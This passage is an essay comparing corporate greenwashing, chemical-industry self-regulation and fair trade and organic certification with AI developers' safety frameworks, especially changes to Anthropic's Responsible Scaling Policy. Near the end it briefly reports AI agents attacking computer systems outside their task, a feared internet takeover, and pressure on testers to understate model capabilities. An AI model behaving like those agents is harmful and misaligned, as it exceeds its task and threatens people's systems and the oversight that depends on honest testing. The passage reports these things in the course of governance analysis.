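The careless firm in the model lies, but real companies rarely need to lie to mislead buyers. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad, to create an overly favorable impression. They cite Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 cruise ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

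Another of their examples is a US government program that let electric utilities voluntarily report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. A utility could report on a successful project and leave out its total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside the program reduced theirs.

Lyon and Maxwell built a mathematical model to explain why investors don't see through this. In the model, a firm has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The manager may learn the results before everyone else. If she reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, investors can't tell whether she is hiding a failure or doesn't know the result. If they were sure she knew, they would infer from her silence that the other activity had failed.

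Lyon and Maxwell then add an activist who investigates firms that report only good news and punishes those caught hiding bad news. This deters greenwashing and leads firms with poor prospects to disclose more, but it also leads some firms with good prospects to stop disclosing anything. A firm that investors already think well of gains little from announcing another success, so even a modest risk of punishment can keep it quiet.

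The activist in Lyon and Maxwell's theory punishes hypocrisy and leaves silent polluters alone. Lyon and Maxwell thought real activists often behaved this way. Activists denounced BP, which frequently talked about its efforts against global warming, at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg. They gave less attention to Exxon, which was among the loudest skeptics about climate change. Lyon and a colleague later extended the theory to firms' "undue modesty" about their good practices, a habit environmental writers now call greenhushing.

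AI companies face a similar choice. The MisAnthropic Statement singled out Anthropic because it had done the most of any developer to make safety its identity, and because its stock sale was approaching. Critics are entitled to hold a company to its own words, but a competitor could reasonably conclude from this that it should promise less and publish fewer test results.

Scrutiny still seems to do more good than harm. In a London School of Economics blog post, researchers who studied environmental disclosures by thousands of companies in 46 countries reported that pressure from civil society and the spread of transparency norms were key influences on whether companies disclosed selectively. Lyon and Maxwell also suggest a way to limit the side effect. Firms with a good environmental management system, a formal procedure for tracking their impact, find it harder to pass off silence as ignorance.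 An AI developer that never tests a model for a dangerous ability has no bad result to hide, but if outsiders knew that every developer had run the same test, they would be suspicious of a missing score.

### Why companies exaggerate

Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, argued that weak regulation is the main reason companies with poor environmental records advertise good ones. The US Federal Trade Commission brought 37 cases over environmental claims between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. Around that time TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, judged that more than 95% of the green products it surveyed were misleading in some way. TerraChoice's standards were strict, but the chance of an official penalty was clearly far below 35%.

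Vague words made enforcement harder. The commission charged Kmart over disposable plates labeled "biodegradable", which might have decomposed in compost but not in the landfills and incinerators where most plates end up. The commission conceded that even a fruit or vegetable might not qualify by that standard. "Safe" is at least as vague when a company applies it to an AI model, since corporate buyers and the AI safety movement mean different things by it.

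Companies also face pressure from customers and investors who want green products, and from competitors who already advertise them. Inside the company, managers may earn bonuses for meeting marketing targets, and the people who write the advertisements may not know what the engineers know. Managers also tend to be too optimistic and to give immediate sales more weight than the risk of a later scandal. None of these causes requires an intent to deceive. An AI company's marketing staff could sincerely promise a safeguard that its researchers privately doubt will work.

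Delmas and Burbano also show how a company can undercut its message without saying anything false. General Electric advertised its environmental work in its "Ecomagination" campaign while lobbying against new clean-air rules. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of something similar. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, lists a more basic tactic among the ways firms misrepresent their use of AI: publishing an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits to support it.

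### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to solve its credibility problem collectively. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for the failures of careless ones. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that such failures often hurt a whole industry, which tempts each firm to leave the work of preventing them to others.

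At the end of the 1980s, the US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring its members to join a program called Responsible Care. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on emissions. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded its own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

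In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger US factories must report their toxic chemical releases every year. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The program grew from 130 member firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these large companies owned about a third of the facilities.

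King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated what a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare companies that made very different products. Then they looked at how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

Members were dirtier than other firms in their lines of business. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to gain from a good reputation. After the program began, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the study controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the program had made members worse, but more confident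 that it hadn't made them improve faster.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the decade. After 1990, non-members reduced their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. Activists and neighbors may have left members alone and focused on non-members. King and Lenox describe the program as a potential "smoke screen" that made good and bad firms look alike, as empty claims do in the model above.

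Their evidence is limited because members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier, and because the codes covered more than emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes earlier research that found members had fewer accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001. So the program may have done some good where companies had their own reasons to act, since an explosion destroys the owner's property as well as endangering the neighbors.

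### What changed when outsiders began to certify

In the 1990s the association added a voluntary review by industry peers and community representatives. The review did little to make companies more transparent. In 1998 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, asked member facilities for information the program required them to share. Li and colleagues report that only a quarter were willing and able to provide it.

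Business customers were unimpressed too. According to Chemical Processing's *Responsible Care Meets ISO*, some skeptics saw the program as "nebulous aspirations" and objected that its reviewers weren't independent. In 2002 the association decided to require certification by outside auditors. Debra Phillips, who managed the program, wrote that members had argued intensely over the change. Some feared that paperwork would replace ethics, and others said nobody had shown that formal management systems improved performance.

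Certification became mandatory in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round of audits by the end of 2007. Two teams of economists compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) uses data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Some economists worked on both studies, so the results are not fully independent.

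Despite such a result, certification may still have had a small benefit that was hard to detect, and there is good reason to expect the benefit to be small. In an early draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained that the auditors certified management systems. A company had to show that it set environmental goals and tracked its progress, but it didn't have to reach any particular level of emissions. Non-members were also already doing much of what the auditors checked, because the law had come to require it. Phillips wrote that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

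King was more hopeful. He wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the industry first resisted his findings but then responded constructively, with new leadership, outside verification and a way to discipline members. He cited a later study he wrote with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That study appeared in 2005, just as certification became mandatory, so it can't show what certification achieved. He also reported that the program had raised chemical companies' stock prices by reducing public concern, but investors could reward the industry for its improved image whether or not its plants were cleaner.

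Responsible Care still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. It also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but does not compare them with non-members. The council says the program eliminates the need for "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burden", so the industry also has a political use for it.

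Certifying that an AI developer ran its promised tests would not rule out means-ends decoupling, in which the tests are run but do little to make the system safer. The value of an audit therefore depends on what the auditor examines, and experiments in other industries suggest that it also depends on who pays the auditor.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The chemical industry had well over a thousand firms, many of them unknown to the public. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and journalists and researchers examine each new release within hours. A false claim about how a public chatbot behaves is therefore fairly likely to be exposed. Claims about what happens inside a company, such as how much computing power its safety team receives, are much harder to check.

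Self-regulation can also be easier when an industry has few companies. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear companies run to inspect one another's plants. Other research credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI developers are few, but they compete fiercely, and no US agency backs their self-regulation in the way the commission backed the institute's.

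A second difference is that AI has business customers. A large bank can hire specialists, run its own tests and write guarantees into a contract, so it is in a far better position than a shopper reading a label. Customers like this helped bring outside certification to the chemical industry. In AI, their expertise should raise the value of honest claims about leaks, errors and unauthorized actions. It helps much less with the risk of rare catastrophes, which even developers don't know how to measure well. AI has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory, which let King and Lenox measure pollution in pounds.

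Some harms from AI would also fall on people who bought nothing, as harms from chemical plants fall on their neighbors. Askell and colleagues note that a car with faulty brakes can injure a pedestrian as well as the driver. But the buyers in the worked example pay only for their own safety. Suppose an AI safeguard costs 6 and is worth 1 to the customer and 50 to everyone else. Even customers who could verify every claim would pay only 1 for it, so a company that installed it would lose 5.

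## How fair trade and organic standards weakened as large firms joined

Responsible Care was weak from the start because chemical companies wrote it for themselves. Fair trade and organic food began with an advantage because critics of the big food companies wrote the rules and inspectors visited farms to check compliance. Both labels then grew by attracting the kind of company their founders had criticized, and some of their rules became easier to meet.

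Jaffee's study of coffee gives the clearest account of how this happened. He drew on 39 interviews he conducted between 2001 and 2010, along with sales figures and the changing rules. Interviews are a good way to learn why people in a movement quarreled, but they can't show what would have happened if Starbucks had never joined.

### From charity shops to Starbucks

Fair trade began as a separate supply chain. In the 1940s and 1950s, organizations such as Ten Thousand Villages bought handicrafts from poor producers and sold them to sympathetic customers. Shoppers could trust these organizations because they existed only to trade fairly, but few people bought from them.

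In 1988 Dutch activists created a label, Max Havelaar, that any coffee brand could use if it bought the beans on certain terms. Similar European labels merged in 1997 into what is now Fairtrade International. Its rules for coffee required a minimum price, advance payment on request, and a premium that growers would spend together. The growers had to be small farmers in democratic cooperatives. An American certifier, now called Fair Trade USA, began work in 1998. The rules applied only to the labeled coffee, so a company could sell it without changing the rest of its business.

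The certifiers then chose to grow through ordinary brands and supermarkets, a strategy they called mainstreaming, which required large buyers. At first, an American company had to buy at least 5% of its coffee on fair trade terms to use the label. The certifier had dropped that requirement by the time Starbucks joined in 2000 with less than 1%. Starbucks did not pass 10% until 2009. By Jaffee's figures, Nestlé's share was below 0.01%. Small roasters that sold only fair trade coffee now shared the seal with companies for which it was a small part of the business.

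The strategy increased sales, with US sales of certified coffee rising from 0.1 million pounds in 1998 to 108.9 million in 2010. But Raynolds (2009) studied different kinds of coffee buyers and found that some relationships with growers were shifting "from partnership to traceability". A buyer could document where its coffee came from without committing to buy from the same growers the next year.

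Growth also changed the certifier's finances. The economist Colleen Haight reported in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (2011) that Fair Trade USA charged retailers 10 cents a pound, and that fees supplied 70% of its $10 million budget in 2009. Elliott (2012) reports in *Is My Fair Trade Coffee Really Fair?* that Starbucks accounted for a fifth of US Fairtrade coffee in 2010. At 10 cents a pound, its fees would come to about $2.2 million a year. Even staff who believed in every rule could hesitate to enforce one that might drive Starbucks away.

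### Prices, plantations and votes

Coffee prices swing widely, so fair trade's central promise is a minimum price that buyers pay even when the market falls below it. The activists set it at $1.26 a pound in 1988 but didn't link it to inflation. Jaffee and Howard (2016), in *Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, calculated that the minimum would have had to reach $2.70 by 2014 to keep its original value to growers, but it was only $1.40. Companies didn't need to lobby for this cut, because inflation reduced the minimum's value every year that nobody raised it.

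The rule on advance payments stayed in place, but buyers often ignored it, and a cooperative that depends on a buyer may not feel able to insist on it.

The most bitter dispute was about plantations. Fairtrade International certified large estates that grew tea or bananas, but it accepted coffee only from cooperatives. Paul Rice, who ran Fair Trade USA and had earlier led a coffee cooperative in Nicaragua, thought this was inconsistent and unfair. In *Fair Trade USA: Why We Parted Ways with FLO* (2012), he wrote that the rules shut out more than 4 million farm workers. His argument was strong because, as Haight observed, the poorest people in coffee are migrant pickers who own no land and so can't join a cooperative of landowners.

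The cooperatives replied that they already grew more than they could sell on fair trade terms. Across all products, small producers' organizations sold only 31% of their harvests on those terms in 2011. They feared that large companies would shift their orders to plantations. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, which had founded the American certifier, took their side. Jim Kleinschmit, who worked at the institute, told Grist for *Fair trade lite* (2011) that it objected to abandoning the cooperatives, and with them the movement's commitment to democracy, though it didn't dispute the need to help plantation workers.

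Opening the fair trade label to plantations weakened the standard for small farmers but offered hired workers benefits they had never had. Whether this counts as co-optation depends on which group the movement was meant to serve.

Growers had little say in Fair Trade USA's decision and held no seats in its governance. In the international body, they had no vote at first, but after more than a decade of pressure they held half the seats in the general assembly and 4 of the 11 on the board. World Tea News reported in *Fair Trade USA Splits with FLO* that when the American organization announced its plans, an alliance of producer networks complained that nobody had consulted them.

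### The split and the rival labels

In September 2011 Fair Trade USA announced that it would leave the international system at the end of the year. It would certify plantations in every crop, starting with coffee, and aimed to double the impact of fair trade by 2015. Its chief executive, Paul Rice, promised to begin with 10 to 20 pilot projects and to check that they didn't harm existing cooperatives.

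By then almost all the small and medium-sized American companies most committed to fair trade had already left the certifier. After the split, shoppers faced four competing labels. Jaffee and Howard compared their rules in the mid-2010s:

| Label | Must companies buy a minimum share? | Can coffee come from plantations? | Do small growers help run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Trade USA | No | Yes | No |
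| Fairtrade America (the international system's new US label) | No | No | Yes, through seats in the international body |
| Fair for Life | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small Producer Symbol | Yes, rising to 25% | No | Yes, they own it |

Starbucks, Green Mountain Coffee, Dole and McDonald's stayed with Fair Trade USA. Ben & Jerry's, Divine Chocolate and Green & Black's moved to Fairtrade America. The soap maker Dr. Bronner's and the yerba mate seller Guayaki chose Fair for Life, which also inspects a company's own labor practices. Few multinationals would welcome such inspections. Equal Exchange, Dean's Beans and Just Coffee used the Small Producer Symbol.

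Two of these new labels were stricter than the old ones in important ways, although researchers had usually expected new labels to undercut existing ones. Competition between standards therefore doesn't always lower them. But strict labels depend on customers who can recognize them. Fair Trade USA and Fairtrade International both let companies put a modified seal on products with as little as 20% certified content, and in a 2013 survey most consumers saw no difference between that seal and the full one. The organizations behind the stricter labels also had much less money to explain them to consumers.

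### Whether growers gained

The first argument for bringing large firms into fair trade is volume. The US market for fair trade coffee reached 108.9 million pounds in 2010. Starbucks accounted for about a fifth of that, or 22 million pounds, more than 200 times what the whole country had bought in 1998. At the current premium of 20 cents a pound, the 2010 total would earn cooperatives about $22 million a year. Small, devoted roasters could hardly have matched that on their own.

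A typical farmer gains less than the full fair trade premium because cooperatives sell only part of their harvest on fair trade terms. A cooperative that earns an extra 20 cents a pound on 31% of its harvest gains about 6 cents a pound overall, before it pays for certification. *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (2015), by Alain de Janvry and colleagues, examined sales by coffee cooperatives in Central America. It found that when fair trade prices were attractive, more growers got certified and each sold a smaller share of their coffee on those terms, which removed most of the benefit.

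Quality can also fall when farmers sell only part of their crop as fair trade. Haight imagines a farmer with two bags of coffee, one worth $1.70 a pound on the open market and the other $1.20, and a fair trade buyer who will take one bag at $1.40. If the farmer sells that buyer the better bag, a pound of each brings in $2.60 in total, compared with $3.10 if the buyer gets the worse one. The farmer therefore sells the worse coffee as fair trade, and drinkers come to expect lower quality from the label.

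Other evidence is more favorable. In *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (2022), Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn studied Costa Rican coffee mills from 1999 to 2014. Certified mills got higher prices, especially when the world price was low and the minimum applied. Farm owners' incomes rose, but unskilled workers' did not. In 2014, researchers at SOAS in London who had surveyed wage workers in Ethiopia and Uganda also found no sign that Fairtrade had improved their pay. The minimum price seems to help when it applies, but it mostly helps people who own land. That supports Rice's complaint about the old system, but it doesn't show that certifying plantations would fix the problem.

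### Coffee, cocoa and sugar up to 2026

Fairtrade International raised its minimum price for standard arabica coffee to $1.80 a pound in August 2023, but Fair Trade USA kept its own at $1.40. Fair Trade USA had consulted more than 500 roasters, importers and retailers and nearly 400 producer organizations, and most of them warned against an increase, according to *Fair Trade USA to maintain minimum prices until end of 2023* (Morrell, 2023). Growers may well have feared losing orders. But coffee traded at around $1.50 that autumn, so Fairtrade International's minimum gave cooperatives about 30 cents a pound more than the market price, while Fair Trade USA's was below the market price and added nothing.

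The two minimums will soon match again. Fairtrade International's rose to $2.00 on December 1, 2026, and Fair Trade USA will adopt the same figure for contracts signed from February 2027 (Brown, *Fair Trade USA Raising Minimum Coffee Prices to New Fairtrade Levels*, 2026). This is an improvement, but it costs buyers nothing yet because the market price hasn't been below $2.00 since March 2024 (Brown, *Fairtrade International Raises Price Minimums Again*, 2026). After inflation, $2.00 plus the premium still buys less than two-thirds of what $1.26 bought in 1988.

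In November 2026, Fairtrade America announced the first rise in the premium for sugar growers since the 1990s, from $60 to $75 a metric ton (*25 Percent Premium Increase Sweetens the Deal for Cane Sugar Farmers*). US consumer prices have roughly doubled in that time.

A certifier can also ask more of large buyers, as Fairtrade is doing in cocoa. Buyers in its new program, Fairer Futures, must commit to a minimum volume each year for at least three years, and Lidl, Action and Coop are among the first retailers to join. According to *How Fairtrade Buyers Will Pay for Cocoa and Cane Sugar in Africa* (2026), buyers also pay a top-up toward a living income when one is due, and cooperatives must pass all of it on to farmers. However, because the minimum is a volume rather than a share of a buyer's purchases, a huge retailer could still join with a commitment that is small for its size.

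Companies can also drop labels altogether. The share of coffee that 14 large roasters and retailers bought through recognized sustainability programs fell to 69.3% in 2025 (Brown, 2026, *GCP Reports Drop in Sustainable Purchasing Among Large Green Coffee Buyers*). Some of those programs belong to coffee companies, including Starbucks, which has run its own since 2004.

### How organic farming became a list of inputs

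Many early supporters of organic farming in California wanted not only food without pesticides but also small, varied farms that built up their own soil and sold to people nearby. The geographer Julie Guthman traced what happened to that idea in *Agrarian Dreams* (2004). Honest growers needed a definition to keep out frauds, and the easiest thing to define was what a farmer could put on a field. An inspector can check a shed and receipts for banned chemicals much more easily than judge whether a farm respects natural cycles. Certifiers, and later the law, therefore relied mainly on lists of permitted and prohibited materials.

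A large grower could then convert a few fields by replacing banned inputs with permitted ones, and otherwise farm much as before. Guthman found that many did so, and that organic farms often relied on the same poorly paid labor as neighboring conventional farms. These growers were following the rules, which left out most of the original critique.

Other changes loosened the rules themselves. In *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards* (2010), Jaffee and Howard linked the pressure on organic standards to the arrival of large food companies. By 2004 General Mills owned Cascadian Farm and Dean Foods owned Horizon Organic, two of the best-known organic brands. "Organic" had a legal definition in the United States by then, so companies that wanted easier rules had to persuade officials or Congress.

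Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower in Maine, sued the Department of Agriculture for allowing synthetic ingredients in processed organic food. In January 2005, a federal appeals court agreed that this broke the law. The Organic Trade Association, which represents the industry, then lobbied Congress, which changed the law that autumn through an amendment to a spending bill.

In 2013 the US Department of Agriculture made a less visible change. It left the list of synthetic substances permitted in organic production as it was but made substances harder to remove. A 15-member advisory board reviews each substance every five years. Before the change, a substance came off the list unless two-thirds of the board voted to keep it, so six opponents could remove it. Afterward, a substance stayed on unless ten members voted to remove it.

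In 2017 the US National Organic Standards Board voted 8 to 7 against banning hydroponic crops, which grow without soil, from organic certification. Some farmers who considered soil central to organic farming responded by founding a stricter label.

The movement also had several victories. In 1997 the department proposed letting organic farmers use genetically engineered crops and sewage sludge, but backed down after receiving more than 275,000 public comments. For years large dairies exploited a rule that required only "access to pasture". In 2010 the department specified at least 120 days of grazing a year. A 2023 rule similarly specified outdoor space for hens, but gave existing egg producers until 2029 to provide it, 27 years after the national standard took effect.

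Supporters of growth can point to the world's organic farmland, which grew from about 11 million hectares in 1999 to nearly 99 million in 2023, although more than half of it is in Australia and is mostly grazing land. Americans bought $71.6 billion of organic products in 2024. A 2015 analysis by David Crowder and John Reganold, which combined studies from several countries, found that organic farming was 22% to 35% more profitable than conventional farming when growers received the higher organic price, and less profitable when they didn't. A big organic farm with ordinary crops and wages is still a large improvement for someone mainly worried about pesticides, but it may be an obstacle for someone who wanted a different kind of agriculture, because shoppers believe they are already supporting that.

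### Warning signs of a weakening standard

Some signs of dilution appear long before anyone rewrites a standard's main promise. In American coffee, the first sign was that the certifier made it easier for companies to join by dropping its 5% requirement, about eleven years before the split. For any voluntary standard, two useful questions are how much of a company's business the promise covers and whether that share has to grow. A low starting share is reasonable if the rules require it to increase.

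Fixed numbers in a standard also need regular review. The fair trade minimum price for coffee lost much of its value even though no one voted to lower it, and an AI safety threshold can similarly become outdated when the product changes. A sound standard includes a date for revising such figures or a formula that updates them.

Another check is to see which of the founders' stated aims have no matching rule. Judging by organic farming, these are likely to be the aims that inspectors find hard to measure. Vague rules are also suspect, since "access to pasture" meant very little until the number of days was specified.

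Procedures can matter more than the rules they produce. A standard has become weaker, even if its text is identical, when a restriction that used to continue unless the board voted to lift it now lapses unless the board votes to keep it. Other bad signs are exceptions passed in an unrelated bill or without a published reason, and a rule-making body that earns more as it certifies more, especially if the people the standard is meant to protect have no vote.

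When the strictest members leave a well-known label, their departure can be evidence that its standards have weakened, because they lose customers by leaving. The small coffee roasters competed with Starbucks, so they had a business motive to complain. But most could have kept the seal and said nothing, and several instead joined labels with stricter requirements.

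## What has happened to AI companies' safety promises

People can check whether a standard has weakened by comparing its old rules with its new ones, as Jaffee did for fair trade coffee. The same comparison is possible for AI safety promises because the leading developers have published frontier safety frameworks since 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US companies also promised world leaders that they would follow these frameworks. Anthropic's record is the easiest to check because the company keeps old versions of its framework online with a log of changes. That may be one reason critics have found so much in the record to object to.

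### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. It defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A footnote allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

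Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes it in the changelog as keeping the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But a new footnote widened the exception. If any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because this would add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to act.

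Anthropic dropped the general commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the industry recommendations] unilaterally". The two lists differ greatly at the highest threshold, where AI can take over or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. There, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even a powerful state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports on the risks.

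An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as roughly able to double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs.

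If Anthropic and two rivals are nearly tied and one rival is careless, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its rivals aren't all safe. People who fear an AI race have this situation in mind, and it is also the one in which pausing would have the greatest downside.

Readers soon complained that the new wording was unclear. On April 2 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two situations. This did not restore the promise, because any company is free to consider pausing.

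### From the pacing essay to the stock market

After Anthropic gave up the pledge, it kept talking about slowing down, but mostly as something the whole industry should do. In June 2026 it called for a pause option that the leading developers would share and could verify. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In late July Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

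In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the slowdown should begin. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was helping to build its successors, so progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

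He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access whatever its rivals did, but made no such promise about limiting its own rate of progress. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October prospectus, where Anthropic accepted evaluators but treated any further limits on the pace of development as useless unless the whole industry took part.

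On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that neither commercial nor political pressure would decide how fast Anthropic develops AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Before he rang the opening bell, he spoke of "an obsession with safety and public benefit", as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He was more specific on CNBC, where he compared AI progress to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic had decided to drive at 90, still 50% faster than before, and to spend the rest of its new capacity on building the model well.

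Eleven days later Amodei announced something closer to a pause. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But starting later doesn't necessarily delay a model's release, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic down.

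In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023 the company had promised to stop if its own safeguards weren't ready, which could happen far more easily. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei also wants a law to block developers from training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This is very nearly Anthropic's old rule, except that the government would impose it on all developers.

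By the report's first test, the promise lost its content. Anthropic announced and explained the change, which counts in its favor. It also introduced regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, but neither obliges it to pause. There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke the pause promise while it was in force, and it withdrew the promise before it had to pause. In February it wrote that the situation it was worried about, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen".

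### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if the careful ones pause and the others don't, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also cited the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, as reported by Firstpost.

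Another argument, from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, is that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company's most important project, so everyone involved in the test had a reason to hope it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict rule could have made the company less honest in its testing.

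His argument is better than the usual complaint that a rule was inconvenient, but Anthropic had alternatives to dropping the pause. It could have let an independent body decide when a model had crossed the threshold. It has taken a step in that direction by providing for outside reviews of some Risk Reports, but it still makes the final decision whether to proceed.

Critics had expected the retreat. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate limits on their returns. After version 3.0 appeared, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that they asked why anyone else would make this commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

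The disagreement is partly about whether the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders, which nobody can measure. Anthropic's reasoning also works for any developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors, and every developer may see itself that way. The result, described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that the companies increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but none thinks it can slow down alone.

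### Smaller changes to the same policy

A pause rule takes effect only when a model crosses a threshold, so a company can also weaken the rule by moving the threshold. Anthropic moved two thresholds in 2026. In February, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Since May, it has covered only AI that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, a harder standard for a model to meet. However, the new version includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the February version applied to far more destructive ones. It would take a weapons expert to say whether the higher bar for ability matters more than the lower bar for harm.

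In July Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the new definition, AI tools could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if something else kept the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress wouldn't indicate. The timing was awkward, since Amodei later wrote that self-improvement had begun to speed up AI at around that time. The threshold would still be crossed if AI doubled the overall pace of progress.

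An earlier change had a similar timing problem. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic decided that its next level of security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. The company argued that biological attacks were more likely to come from the many users who might get around a model's safeguards than from the few employees able to steal it. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic loosened the rule about a week before first applying it, which invites suspicion.

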